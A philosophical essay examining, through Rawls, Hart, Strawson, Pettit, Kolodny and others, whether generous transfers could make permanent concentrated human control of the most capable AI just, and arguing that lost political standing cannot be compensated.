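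This affects how the difference principle works. Rawls starts from an equal division of income and asks when inequality is acceptable. Paying some people more can encourage them to produce more, and up to a point everyone gains. Beyond that point, in what Rawls calls the conflict segment, the better off can gain only at the expense of the others. The difference principle is an agreement to stop where the conflict segment begins.

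Machines can produce without financial incentives. In the example of the thousand people, an equal division would give everyone 109, instead of 1,000 for each controller and 100 for everyone else. If the AI would produce just as much under an equal division, the controllers' extra income doesn't benefit anyone else, and the difference principle requires them to give it up. They may have needed the prospect of riches to develop the AI, but that reason for the inequality weakens once the AI exists and can improve itself. A transfer of 100 would then fall short of reciprocity, even though it would be generous by any ordinary standard.

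People whom AI has replaced differ from people who choose not to work. Rawls sometimes sounds as if he thinks people who contribute nothing aren't owed anything. In *Political Liberalism* he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and would have no claim to public funds. But the surfer leaves other people to do work that he could share, and someone whom AI has replaced doesn't.

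Rawls also has a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on work. He holds that institutions should let people benefit from native talent, social position and luck only in ways that benefit everyone. Nobody deserves to be born with a gift for mathematics or to have joined the right company a year before its systems overtook the others. If the controllers got their position through advantages like these, others could have a claim of justice on what the AI produces, whether or not they helped to build it.

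Transfers to people who don't work are also ordinary. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country pays large sums to people whose labor has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. A retired bus driver doesn't become a ward of the taxpayers when his pension starts, though he did pay in while he was working. A woman whose disability has always kept her from paid work may have paid in very little, but she is still a full citizen, with the same vote on disability benefits as the people who finance them.

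Contribution therefore can't be necessary for membership. The vote is more plausibly necessary, particularly when people no longer contribute. Rawls's idea of reciprocity requires terms that are acceptable to those who gain less, and in an ordinary economy those people can show that the terms aren't acceptable by striking, quitting or voting. AI makes strikes and resignations ineffective, so people would have to rely more on having a say than they do now. Concentrated control removes that say when they have already lost the alternatives.

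Gratitude is the wrong attitude for honoring an arrangement as just. Some recipients would surely feel grateful, and a defender could argue that they might affirm the arrangement for that reason, since people respond in kind to generosity. But a woman who is grateful for her transfer thinks the controllers could rightly have kept it. If she thinks it is hers by right, she has no more reason to thank them than a pensioner has to thank the clerk who pays him, and she may start to wonder why they alone decide the amount.

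### Money, capital or the AI itself

Controllers could provide for people in many ways besides sending them money. Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing wealth after AGI (AI and robotics that could take over people's work) and rank them by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the wealth. A universal basic income pays cash. Universal basic services provide free essentials such as housing, food and health care. A sovereign wealth fund owns capital for the public and pays out the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each person her own shares, which she may be forbidden to sell. Under the proposal that gives people the most control, they would own particular machines and have a switch that could shut those machines down.

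This resembles a contrast Rawls draws between two kinds of society with private property. Welfare-state capitalism lets a small class own nearly all the means of production, then redistributes income to those who end up with too little. Rawls worries that it may create a discouraged underclass that depends on welfare and takes no part in public life. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education widely from the start, so people can manage their own affairs on a roughly equal footing. It also keeps a small group from controlling the economy and, through it, politics.

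A guaranteed income seems to belong with welfare-state capitalism, but under concentrated control it would give people less than that. In the scheme that Trammell and Ho describe, people who receive a basic income still vote for the policymakers who tax and regulate firms. Without those votes, the scheme looks more like another possibility they mention, in which each owner of the robots keeps making transfers because the other owners expect it and their cooperation is valuable. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. The reliability of the controllers' promise matters more once their control is permanent, but even a perfectly reliable allowance would leave the recipients dependent, because the controllers would decide how much to pay or would already have decided it permanently.

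A fixed share of output would be better than an allowance that the controllers revised every year. Rawls makes a similar point about a company like Dunkin' Donuts, which could bargain separately with each franchisee and take more from those that do well, or set one fair percentage for everyone and keep it fixed. He thinks the fixed percentage creates more trust, because nobody has to fear that success will lead to worse terms. Recipients of a fixed share would be spared a similar worry. But the controllers wouldn't need the recipients the way a franchiser needs its shops, and the recipients, unlike franchisees, would have no choice about entering the arrangement.

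Shares in AI companies look more promising because an owner has a right to her dividends. Non-voting shares would otherwise work much like cash payments. Voting shares would also give her some influence over what the AI does, and if the public held enough of them, it could replace the managers and so end concentrated control. A public wealth fund could also use its votes to govern the companies it owned, but citizens would share in that power only if they could choose who ran the fund.

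Trammell and Ho observe that switches would give people a power similar to a strike. Workers used to be able to stop production by staying home, and owners of machines could stop it by turning them off. They admit the idea might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely risky. A switch also would not let its owner help decide what to do instead. But a person who can stop some of the AI is no longer merely a dependent, and controllers whom many such people could stop would not have the final authority that defines the arrangement.

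The controllers could also give everyone direct use of AI systems, which would be worth more than cash to many people. A woman in a small town could have an excellent AI doctor, lawyer and tutor for her children, and perhaps an AI staff of hundreds to run whatever company she liked. These systems would help her manage her own affairs, which is a large part of what Rawls wants from widespread ownership, but they would help her contest the controllers' decisions only if the controllers let them. The controllers would decide what her AI refused to do, and would have a strong reason to make it refuse to help organize against them. If she owned a system that they could not alter or switch off, she would have some independence, though much less than they had with the most capable AI.

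| What people receive | What they can do if they object to how the controllers use the AI | Does it fit concentrated control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or free services | Complain, or spend the money on something else | Yes |
| Dividends from a public fund | Choose who runs the fund, if there are elections | Only if the fund can't overrule the controllers |
| Non-voting shares | Sell them, if the rules allow it | Yes |
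| Voting shares | Replace the managers, if enough others agree | Only if the public can't outvote the controllers |
| Machines with a switch | Stop part of production | No, if enough people have one |
| Use of AI systems | Whatever the controllers let the AI help with | Yes |

Transfers that are compatible with concentrated control leave people as dependents, even if some are very rich and capable. Making them members would require giving them power over the controllers, which would end the arrangement because concentrated control excludes that power by definition. A defender therefore can't solve the problem by designing a better transfer.

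Even if the income were paid in cash, people could spend it on nearly anything except a say over the AI, because the controllers would have to make sure that nobody could buy control at any price. Trammell and Ho note that recipients of a basic income could buy voting shares if they wanted some control. In the example of the thousand people, the 990 recipients have 99,000 between them and the ten controllers have 10,000, so the recipients could easily outbid the controllers if control were for sale. They might not manage it in practice, because each person would have little reason to pay for a tiny fraction of a vote, but the controllers could not rely on that.

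### Whether a large enough sum could replace a say

A defender may accept that recipients would be dependents but reply that they would be very well paid for it. If losing a say is a harm, some amount of money might make up for it. Rawls's priority of liberty over wealth rules out that trade, but his reasons for the priority changed over time, and some are weaker than others against an offer this large.

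In a passage from the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, quoted in the university course handout *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, Rawls argued that societies meet people's most urgent wants first as they get richer, so each further gain in wealth matters less. People also become more interested in pursuing their own spiritual and cultural lives, and in having some control over the rules they live under. He concluded that beyond some point it is irrational, from the standpoint of the original position, to accept less liberty for the sake of more wealth.

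The diminishing value of money is not enough to establish this argument, in which the generosity of the transfers seems to count against the defender because the richer people already are, the less any further payment should tempt them. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that every tenfold increase in income adds one unit of well-being and that having a say is worth three units. Then a thousandfold increase in income would always make up for not having a say. Someone with an income of 50 would break even at 50,000, an enormous sum, but one that advanced AI might produce.

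The conclusion follows if there is a limit to how much money can improve a person's well-being. Suppose instead that an income of *x* gives a person 10 − 100/*x* units of well-being, so that 20 gives her 5, 50 gives her 8, and no income gives her 10. A say is again worth 3. A person with an income of 20 and a say has 8 units, and she would gain by giving up her say for any income above 50. A person with an income of 50 and a say has 11, more than any income could give her without a say. In this version, growth does eventually make people unwilling to give up liberty for any amount of money, and the trade makes sense only for people who are still fairly poor. Rawls thought that harsh enough conditions could justify limiting liberty, but shared control with a satisfactory income would not be such a case.

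A defender can reply that AI might raise the limit. Rawls assumed only the less urgent wants would remain in a rich society. But people urgently want to stay alive, and today even a billionaire can't buy a cure for most kinds of dementia. If transfers could pay for an extra fifty years of good health, the next increase in income might matter more than the last. The first-edition argument doesn't rule this out.

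### Hart's two losers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized the priority of liberty on other grounds in 1973. *Hart on Rawls on Liberty* describes two people he imagined. One lives in a society that has surrendered its political liberties to grow richer, but he badly wants to exercise those liberties and cares nothing for the extra wealth. The other lives under Rawls's priority rule, at the bottom of a society just rich enough for the rule to apply, and would gladly give up his political liberties for more wealth. Hart didn't see how the parties could know which position was worse.

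Any large society would include both men, and advanced AI makes the choice between them more pressing. Hart's first man would be rich, powerless and miserable under concentrated control with transfers, while the second would have half the income he might have had, and a vote he never used, if control were shared.

To judge the strains of commitment, the parties have to ask whether each man could honor the arrangement he lives under. They don't have to decide which man is worse off. If shared control provides a satisfactory income, the second man can probably honor it. He would rather have more money, but he keeps all his liberties, nobody is placed above him, and he can ignore politics if it bores him. The first man would have to affirm all his life that it is right for him to go without what he most wants, in exchange for something he doesn't want at all. The parties have much less reason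 to be confident that he could honor his arrangement.

A weakness of this answer is that it assumes the second man loses only comfort. If shared control slowed medical research, his daughter might die of a disease that would have been curable two years earlier under concentrated control. He too might then find it impossible to affirm the arrangement, and still having his vote would not console him.

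### How Rawls revised the priority of liberty

Rawls responded to Hart's criticisms with what he calls "a quite different characterization" of the basic liberties and their priority. He admits that *A Theory of Justice* had used two conflicting ways of picking out the basic liberties. One was to aim for the most extensive set, which makes sense only in the least important cases. The other relied on citizens' rational interests without explaining those interests well enough. The new account picks out the basic liberties by the capacities they protect.

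In the first-edition argument, a person wants both wealth and liberty, and she puts liberty first because she already has enough wealth. In the revised account, she needs the political liberties in order to judge her society's institutions and act on that judgment. A payment for giving up those liberties would help her do other things, but it couldn't replace the opportunity to do this, just as a large salary can't replace a juror's right to hear the evidence.

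A defender might offer a compromise in which people go on electing governments to manage schools, parks and local taxes, and only the most capable AI is outside their control. Under Rawls's revised account, society may regulate a basic liberty so long as it protects the liberty's "central range of application." It may set rules about who speaks when, for example, but may not ban criticism of the constitution. If AI ran most of the economy, the administration and the armed forces, decisions about AI would be near the center of politics, and elections that couldn't affect them would be mostly about details.

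Rawls wants a constitution to settle the basic liberties once and for all, so that parties don't keep fighting over which religions to tolerate or who may vote. He puts these questions beyond ordinary politics to guarantee everyone the same liberties. A defender of concentrated control could cite this as a precedent, but the arrangement they defend would guarantee ten people a power that nobody else has.

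### If people would trade differently

*Justice as Fairness* contains a graph that seems to show why no payment could be enough. It plots the utility of a society's worst-off group against how well the society satisfies Rawls's two principles. The curve rises steeply until the principles are fully satisfied, then bends sharply and becomes nearly flat, so people gain little from anything better. A society that restricts the basic liberties lies well down the steep part of the curve.

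Rawls includes the graph to show how a utilitarian would interpret his argument, with the parties protecting themselves against a steep loss of utility. He considers this kind of doctored utility function trivial, because it reflects what free and equal citizens need rather than what anyone actually prefers. The steep part of the curve therefore expresses the priority of liberty but gives no independent reason for it. A defender who thinks most people would happily give up their votes for a high enough income can draw a much gentler curve, and the graph doesn't show that her curve is wrong.

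She may well be right about most people. Some care intensely about politics, many follow it from a distance, and others would sell their vote for the price of a holiday. Rawls seems to ignore this, since he gives everyone the same curve. If people do differ, it might be fairer to let each of them decide whether to keep their say or sell it.

Letting people choose whether to sell their say would be fairer, but it would not guarantee concentrated control. Enough people might refuse that they could still remove the controllers, and the arrangement requires that nobody outside the small group have that power. To secure it, the controllers would have to take away the say of those who refused and pay them an amount they had already turned down. That payment would not compensate them, however many others were happy with the bargain.

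Behind the veil of ignorance, a party doesn't know whether the person she represents would trade his say for income. If she guarantees everyone a say and he turns out not to want it, he has lost some income. If she gives it up and he would never have traded it, no transfer will make up for the loss, and he still has to affirm the exchange.

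## Is the strain resentment or something deeper?

If no transfer can make up for losing a say, we should be able to explain what the loss is. Suppose a woman with a guaranteed income of 100 finds that she can't honor a commitment to concentrated control. She may envy the controllers what they have. She may resent them because she believes they have wronged her. Her self-respect may have suffered, so that her plans no longer seem worth carrying out. Or she may have lost her standing as someone the people in charge must answer to.

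She could have all of these troubles at once, but they would not count equally in the original position. Rawls assumes the parties are not motivated by envy and considers it only afterwards, as a possible reason to reconsider the principles. He calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, and thinks the parties would avoid the conditions that undermine it "at almost any cost."

### Telling envy from resentment

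Rawls defines envy as hostility toward people who are better off than us, even when their advantages take nothing away from us. An envious person would give up something of her own to reduce what others have. In the example of the thousand people, she might accept an income of 90 rather than 100 if this cut each controller's income from 1,000 to 500. Resentment, by contrast, is a moral feeling. Someone who resents having less must believe that others have more because of unjust institutions or wrongful conduct, and she must be ready to show how.

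Other people can gain a share of final authority over the AI only if the controllers give some up, so wanting an equal say means wanting the controllers to have less power, which can look like envy. Rawls describes a poor peasant society whose members believe that total wealth is fixed, so that one person's gain is another's loss. He thinks what observers call envy there may really be resentment, because, given that belief, justice would require equal shares. The peasants are mistaken about wealth, but the same belief about final authority over the AI would be true.

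Rawls also suggests that we can tell whether a complaint about injustice is only disguised envy by checking whether the person applies her principle when she would lose by it. Suppose the controllers offer to make the woman the eleventh controller. If accepting would end her complaint, she probably just wanted what they had. If she would still want everyone to share control, even if it meant losing her new income, she is acting on a principle.

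The better-off can also be accused of bad motives. Rawls calls them grudging when they want others to stay in their place, and spiteful when they withhold benefits they don't need themselves. Controllers might be spiteful in this sense if they refused to let a town decide how its AI doctors should treat the dying, though they had no interest in the matter themselves. Rawls thinks people should examine the principles each side sincerely holds before believing accusations against either.

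Rawls calls envy excusable when a person's position is so much worse than others' that it wounds her self-respect, and nobody could reasonably expect her to feel differently. He thinks hostile envy becomes likely when people doubt their own worth and abilities, when daily life painfully reminds them of their position, and when they see no constructive alternative to making the better off lose something. Generous transfers might prevent most of the painful reminders, since people mainly compare themselves with those around them and the controllers could live quietly. But people who disliked the arrangement would have no constructive way to change it, and they could not make the controllers lose anything either, because an AI-run army would protect them. In Rawls's account, that leaves "resignation and apathy," which is close to the withdrawal he later described.

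Excusable envy can't be the most basic explanation of the strain, because it is a reaction to damaged self-respect and doesn't explain what caused the damage.

### Why resentment can't show that the arrangement is wrong

If resentment presupposes a wrong, a critic of concentrated control has to identify that wrong before she can use resentment as evidence of injustice. Otherwise she argues in a circle, saying that the control is unjust because people without a say could not honor it, that they could not honor it because they would resent it, and that they would resent it because it is unjust.

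P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) treats resentment as a natural reaction to the ill will or indifference behind what someone does. If one man treads on another's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the injured man will normally resent only the contempt. Strawson thinks people need no outside justification for having such reactions at all, because they come with living among other people. But he accepts that resentment can be misplaced in a particular case, as when the injured man learns that the other one slipped. A critic who says that people without a say would resent the controllers would therefore still need to show that the resentment was warranted, since controllers who meant well might be able to show that there was nothing to resent.

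Another way out is to treat the claim that people would feel resentment as a prediction. Perhaps they would be angry whether or not they had good reason, and a society should not ask for promises that people will be too angry to keep. This avoids the circle but gives too much weight to anger. Aristocrats who lose their privileges may be furious for the rest of their lives. Rawls discusses a majority that feels hatred at the mere thought of certain religious or sexual practices, and he holds that such feelings count for nothing against equal liberty. If anger alone could show that people cannot honor an arrangement, the aristocrats' anger would count against ending their privileges, and the majority's anger would count against religious freedom.

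In *Rawls and Rousseau*, Jubb (2011) raises a similar worry about the whole argument. Even if a society that ignored the strains of commitment would damage its members or fall apart, it wouldn't follow that the members have a claim of justice against this, because human beings may just not be very well suited to justice.

The argument needs an interest that meets three conditions. We can describe it without first deciding whether concentrated control is just, nobody can reasonably expect a person to give it up for life, and concentrated control damages it in a way that transfers cannot repair. If such an interest exists, people cannot promise in good faith to honor the arrangement. They would also be right to resent the arrangement, but their resentment would be a result of the damage, and the argument would no longer depend on it.

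### Self-respect and the need for equal standing

Self-respect is an obvious candidate for this interest. Rawls says it has two parts: the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to carry it out. Transfers would help with the confidence, since a woman who wanted to build boats could afford timber, a workshop and an AI naval architect. The conviction depends more on other people. Rawls thinks it is normally enough to belong to one group whose members value what one does, even if the group achieves nothing remarkable. Boat-building clubs, choirs and churches would survive under concentrated control, and people would have more time for them.

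Rawls says such groups are enough when citizens also respect one another's ends in public life, a condition that a defender might overlook. In a just society, according to Rawls, people's self-respect rests on the public distribution of basic rights and liberties, not on their share of income. If it rested on relative income, one person could gain status only when someone else lost it, whereas a society can give everyone the same liberties. A society that gave some people less liberty would publicly establish their inferiority, which he thinks would be humiliating.

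It is less clear that this would humiliate someone who had never cared about politics. Rawls says that shame depends on a person's aspirations, so people who never tried to be musicians feel no shame about lacking musical ability. The boat builder might likewise feel no shame about having no say in governing AI. Self-respect in Rawls's full sense also depends on many things that have nothing to do with politics. An equal vote would not persuade a bad poet that his poems were worth writing. Concentrated control threatens one part of self-respect, a person's sense of being an equal among the people she lives with.

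Jubb traces this sense of equality to what Jean-Jacques Rousseau called *amour-propre*, the concern people have for how they stand in relation to others. In *Rousseau on Amour-Propre*, Dent argues that it need not be the vice many readers have taken it to be, a desire to be above other people, and that directing it to its proper end rules out subjecting others. Rawls taught a similar interpretation in his lectures, describing *amour-propre* in its natural form as a need for equal standing, in which people accept one another's claims as limits on what they may do. Everyone can satisfy this need at once, which would be impossible if everyone wanted to be above others.

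Jubb points out that Rawls's complaint against utilitarianism closely resembles this account. A person who has to accept lower prospects for her whole life because others gain more does not have equal standing with them, even though the utilitarian counts a unit of her well-being the same as anyone else's. Controllers could make the same mistake with the best intentions. If they told their AI to give everyone's welfare equal weight, the woman would count for as much as any controller in its calculations, but she still could not make a claim that the controllers had to accept as a limit on their own conduct.

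Jubb also argues that equal standing should matter so much because of what a person needs to direct her own life. She needs a secure sense of her own worth, and she needs to live under principles that she knows and could give to herself. Otherwise she is only subject to justice and has no part in making it. Principles of justice are supposed to protect people's ability to act for themselves, so principles that damage this ability would undermine their own purpose. This avoids the circularity, because one can say what a person needs to direct her life before deciding whether anyone has wronged her.

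AI weakens one part of this explanation. Jubb says that justice depends on people enacting it through their own acts, so principles that ruin people's agency would also ruin the means of carrying out those principles. Under concentrated control, machines could carry out the principles instead, but the damage to people's lives would remain, and they would still have a claim against it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen would have objected that an argument like this isn't about justice. He thought publicity and finality were at most useful features of the rules by which a society regulates itself. On his view, a principle of justice could be true even if people could not live with it. Jubb replies that Cohen lets people give some extra weight to their own projects instead of sacrificing everything to equality, and that this seems to admit a similar limit on what justice can demand. The disagreement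 matters less to the parties, because they are choosing rules to live by.

Jubb takes an objection by Frederick Neuhouser more seriously. Neuhouser thinks people want to be esteemed for what they excel at as well as respected as equals, and that equal respect can't replace esteem. If so, a society where everyone had a say could still be full of anxiety about status. A defender of concentrated control might add that it would provide esteem just as well, since people would have the time and money to become excellent at things. But that would help only if esteem could replace equal respect, and a celebrated violinist whom the law treated as an inferior would still lack that respect.

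### Kindly masters and inferiority

Philip Pettit, who defends a republican idea of freedom, gives an example of someone who lacks standing but suffers no obvious harm. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes the example, in which a slave has a generally kind master who never interferes in his life but could at any moment. Pettit considers the slave unfree. By his definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. On this view, a person escapes domination only by having some reciprocal power over whoever governs her.

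Controllers of the most capable AI would fit this definition no matter how kind they were. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests measuring power over people by how strongly it can affect them, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it. A kindly slaveholder may have nearly complete power over a few dozen people, while the controllers could have comparable power over nearly everyone. Even if they never used it, people would still depend on them to keep holding back.

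Hamilton cites Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as critics who prefer to define freedom as non-interference. On this kind of view, a slave is less free to the extent that his master is likely to stop him from doing things, or that he must flatter the master to be left alone. A master who was certain never to interfere, and needed no flattery, would take away none of the slave's freedom. This objection is particularly strong in the generous version of concentrated control, which by definition leaves people their personal freedoms. If Carter and Kramer are right, the woman is as free as she would be under shared control in everything except politics. She can still complain that nobody has to listen to her, but not that anyone interferes with her.

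In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues instead that the kindly master troubles us because the slave is his inferior. On his account, people have a complaint when they stand below another person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard and nothing tempers the difference. An employee takes orders from her manager, but she can quit, the orders stop when she goes home, and each of them has one vote. Under concentrated control, the woman could not leave, and she and the controllers would not govern as equals in any other setting.

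Kolodny also argues that Pettit's account condemns too much. Almost any large group of neighbors could overpower one member if the rest agreed to, so on a strict reading of Pettit, everyone is always dominated. Kolodny's account avoids this because a group that could join forces but hasn't is not anyone's superior.

But if the controllers gave up their power to an AI that no person directed, Kolodny's complaint would no longer apply, because it is about inferiority to other people. The woman would still have no say. One could accept this and conclude that rule by a machine would be less degrading than rule by ten people, though perhaps more frightening. The case also suggests that being beneath someone and having nobody who must answer to you are separate complaints.

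Concentrated control would not usually take this form. Lazar holds that when designers or operators keep effective control of a system, they have the power and the system is their tool. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and aren't swayed by hunger or pride. But they think this works only if, for example, a bank's customers can challenge its loan algorithm and citizens have equal influence over its officials. Nobody would have influence over the controllers, so even a perfectly consistent AI would apply rules that only they had chosen.

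Strawson's essay helps explain what it is like to lack this kind of standing. When we take what he calls the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train, rather than someone to argue with, resent or forgive. Doctors can take this attitude towards a delirious patient and still be very kind to her. If she says they are wronging her, they note it as a symptom and don't try to answer it. Benevolent controllers could treat everyone else like this, and their AI might respond to complaints by finding out what would make people feel better.

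The controllers could also choose to explain themselves. Rawls thinks people have a duty of mutual respect, which includes being willing to explain their actions, especially when they overrule someone's claims. Controllers who did this sincerely would treat the woman as a person with reasons of her own, which is much better than managing her. But she still couldn't require an explanation or do anything about a bad one.

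### Whether self-respect depends on having a vote

Most citizens of democracies can't do much about a bad explanation either. In *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, Krishnamurthy (2013) nevertheless defends Rawls's claim that citizens' self-respect depends on an equal vote. She argues that citizens base their sense of equal worth on being able to judge questions of justice and form their own view of what is good. A society that denies the vote to a racial minority it could easily include implies that the minority's judgment about public life is worth less than other people's. Excluded groups are also likely to lose out in practice. In one of her examples, rich donors control legislation and the garbage dumps end up in the state where the poor live, which implies that poor people's interests deserve less concern.

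Krishnamurthy insists that a person who lacks an equal vote has good reason to feel disrespected, not just that people happen to feel this way. She has that reason even if she would never have voted, just as women would rightly be insulted by a ban on women voting even if few of them ever voted. So the boat builder does lose something, even though politics bores her.

In *Political Liberty: Who Needs It?*, Jason Brennan doubts that the connection is so firm. He argues that a single vote has almost no power, and that people associate votes with status only because of a convention they could change. Arithmetic supports the first point. If *n* other people vote by tossing fair coins, the chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about √(2/(π*n*)), or roughly one in 1,250 when *n* is a million. If each of them instead has a 51 percent chance of voting for one particular side, the chance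 of a tie is far below one in a trillion.

Suppose a country gives every adult a silver ring as a sign of membership but gives none to immigrants. The immigrants would have reason to feel insulted. The country could fix this by giving them rings, or by no longer treating rings as important. Brennan's argument suggests that people could likewise stop treating votes as a sign of equal membership, and that a society under concentrated control could find another sign.

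People can govern by combining their votes, however, which they cannot do with rings. Under shared control, the 990 people who would lose their say under concentrated control could together outvote the other ten on anything, even though any one of their votes would rarely be decisive. Under concentrated control, they could not change any decision even if they all agreed. Brennan is right that one person loses very little power when she alone loses her vote, but that is a poor measure of the power people lose when nearly everyone loses their vote.

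A caste society is also a possible counterexample to the connection with self-respect, because its lower castes may keep their self-respect by believing that God values every station equally. Rawls answers that the parties rely on true general beliefs, so they cannot rely on a belief in a fixed natural order, assuming that belief is false. Krishnamurthy finds this unsatisfying because it fits badly with the value Rawls usually gives to religious belief. Her own reply to the example is that a person can feel self-respect without valuing herself properly as a free and equal citizen, like a wife who takes pride in deferring to her husband in everything.

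This reply is enough for people who already see themselves as free and equal citizens, as Rawls assumes they do. But it can't rule out that some people could sincerely honor rule by a few.

### Less of a say and no say

The philosopher Steven Wall raised another difficulty in 2006. If self-respect requires equal political liberty, he asked, how could Rawls write that "plural voting may be perfectly just"? Rawls was discussing John Stuart Mill, who proposed giving extra votes to educated people. *One Person, at Least One Vote?* notes that Wall thinks *A Theory of Justice* leaves room for plural voting, while Charles Beitz and Krishnamurthy seem to doubt it.

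Rawls compares the state to a ship. Passengers let the captain steer because he knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. If some citizens were wiser and shared everyone's aims, the others might reasonably give their opinions more weight. Rawls says he uses Mill's proposal only as an illustration, but he also reports a tenet of classical liberalism that goes further. According to that tenet, if people had to choose between the political liberties and all the others, it would be far preferable to live under a good sovereign who respected the others and upheld the rule of law. That closely matches the generous version of concentrated control that a defender would describe.

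Rawls's conditions are much less helpful to the defender. According to Rawls, anyone who proposes unequal political liberty has to justify it to those who get less by showing that it makes their other liberties more secure. Because liberty has priority over wealth, the size of the transfers is irrelevant. The ship is also a doubtful analogy for AI. The passengers have already agreed where they are going, whereas people would disagree about both what the most capable AI should do and how it should do it. Owning the AI also doesn't show that someone is wise.

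Krishnamurthy thinks that Mill's proposal would fail Rawls's conditions in practice. People understand their own interests better than other people's, so they tend to apply principles in their own favor, and an education at Oxford or Cambridge doesn't prevent this. She thinks some inequalities of power aren't insulting, though. Judges have more authority than other citizens, but other citizens may never have wanted the job, or they may lack the skills for it. Voters in Wyoming have more influence in the United States Senate than voters in New York, but this protects a small state that larger ones might otherwise ignore.

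Mill sharply distinguished having a smaller say from having none. He thought that only a fool would take offense at someone else's greater weight, but that everyone has a right to feel insulted at "being made a nobody." He also wanted to limit the extra votes, so that the educated could protect themselves from laws that favored the uneducated at their expense but could not pass similar laws for their own benefit.

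The thousand-person example shows roughly where that limit falls. Suppose everyone votes on how to use the AI, but each of the ten controllers has several votes.

| Votes for each controller | The controllers' votes in total | Supporters they need among the other 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 491 |
| 10 | 100 | 446 |
| 98 | 980 | 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

With 10 votes each, the controllers have more influence than anyone else but must still persuade nearly half the others. With 98, they need only six supporters, though the other 990 people could still defeat them by voting unanimously. With 100, they always win if they vote together. The increase from 10 to 98 only reduces the others' influence, but the last two votes remove their ability to prevail even when they all agree. A defender who offered people one vote each under this last rule would therefore not be giving them a say.

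Rawls, following Mill, thinks that a vote educates a person as well as giving her power, because she is expected to have political opinions, and forming them teaches her to consider interests other than her own. This is true to some extent even when others have more votes, because they may need her support and so have to give her reasons. If no one needs her support, she can still follow public affairs, but she doesn't take part in them.

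### Four changes to the arrangement

If envy, resentment, damaged self-respect and lost standing are different, some changes to the arrangement should ease some of them but not others. The table lists the expected effects of four such changes.

| Change | Envy | Resentment | Damaged self-respect | Lost standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the transfers | Fades somewhat | Fades if it was about income | Confidence improves, public status doesn't | Remains |
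| Hide the controllers' wealth | Fades most | Remains, and may grow | Fewer painful reminders, same status | Remains |
| Make the controllers benevolent | Mostly remains | Fades if it was about contempt | Improves in daily life | Remains |
| Choose the controllers by fair lottery | May fade a little | Fades if it was about how they got power | Improves considerably | Remains |

Doubling the transfers would raise the woman's income from 100 to 200. If the controllers still had 1,000 each, they would have five times her income rather than ten times, and she might envy them less. She would also have more means to carry out her plans. But if she objected to having no part in decisions about the AI, the extra money would not address her objection.

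Hiding the controllers' wealth should reduce envy the most, because people seldom envy what they don't notice, but it wouldn't change who decides what the AI does. The controllers could live modestly without deceiving anyone, and Rawls expects the better off in a just society to avoid showing off. Lying about their wealth would violate his requirement that people know how their institutions work, and it would give anyone who found out a new reason for resentment.

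Strawson thought people resent contempt or indifference, and benevolent controllers would show neither. Rawls distinguishes people who seek unjust power for wealth or security from those who enjoy mastery and those who delight in humiliating others. Benevolent controllers would have none of these motives. But a person can also resent an institution, and she might think the controllers' authority unjust while liking them personally. If they were kind but never treated her objections as reasons, she might even find their kindness harder to bear.

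A fair lottery would have a stronger effect on self-respect. Each of the thousand people would have a one percent chance of becoming a controller, so losing would not imply that anyone thought the loser's judgment inferior. This weakens Krishnamurthy's argument that exclusion expresses an unequal valuation of people's judgment. The lottery would also explain why these ten people rule rather than others, but not why any ten people should. A slave whose master had won him in a fair draw would still be a slave. The losers would still have to honor the result, like the gambler who promised to accept it.

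Now suppose the controllers make all four changes. The woman has 200, and ten modest, well-meaning people decide what the AI does. She might have been one of them. One year they have the AI dam the river where she builds her boats. She writes to them. Their reply is kind, and they generously offer her a workshop on another river, but they still build the dam. She has little left to envy and no ill will to resent. But she can't make them reconsider, even if everyone in the valley joins her.

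The test partly guarantees this result, since none of the changes gives anyone power over the controllers, and lost standing means lacking that power. It still shows that a defender can't dismiss the whole complaint as envy or resolve it by being kind, but it doesn't show how much the remaining loss would matter to people. Some of the valley's residents might move without minding much, and experiments on what people will accept when they have had no voice are better evidence about that than an imaginary dam.

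A change in the other direction separates the complaints just as clearly. The controllers keep their 1,000 and flaunt it, and everyone else stays at 100, but the 990 can now remove the controllers by majority vote. People might envy the controllers more than ever, but control would no longer be concentrated. The next time the woman wrote about a dam, the people in charge would have to do more than reply kindly.

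## What difference does it make that the control is permanent?

The woman whose river the controllers dammed can't hope for an election that brings in people who might remove the dam. Her children will have to write their letters to the same ten controllers, or to successors those ten have picked. Permanence needs separate discussion because most of the complaints considered so far would apply almost as well to a group that ruled for a single year, and because Rawls's theory seems at first to make permanence harmless.

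### Permanent principles and permanent rulers

Rawls's parties choose principles that will hold forever. Mandle and Reidy describe them as "permanently consigning" the people they represent to one scheme of cooperation. Someone defending concentrated control could argue that its permanence is therefore no objection, since a party who may bind people forever to Rawls's two principles can hardly reject another arrangement for being permanent.

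This argument is mistaken because permanent principles don't require permanent rulers. Under Rawls's principles, voters choose a legislature for limited terms and hold it to account, everyone recognizes a loyal opposition, and a firm majority can eventually get what it wants, by amending the constitution if necessary. The parties in the original position fix the standards by which citizens judge laws and governments, and citizens can use those standards to replace both. A farmer who loses a vote on a dam can spend thirty years campaigning to remove it, and she may win. Permanent concentrated control fixes both the principle that a few people may hold irremovable authority over the AI and who those people are.

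Rawls's principles are also permanent only in the way a promise is. People keep to them because they accept them, and a generation that stopped accepting them could abandon them, rightly or wrongly. If machines enforced the arrangement, it would continue even if everyone stopped believing in it.

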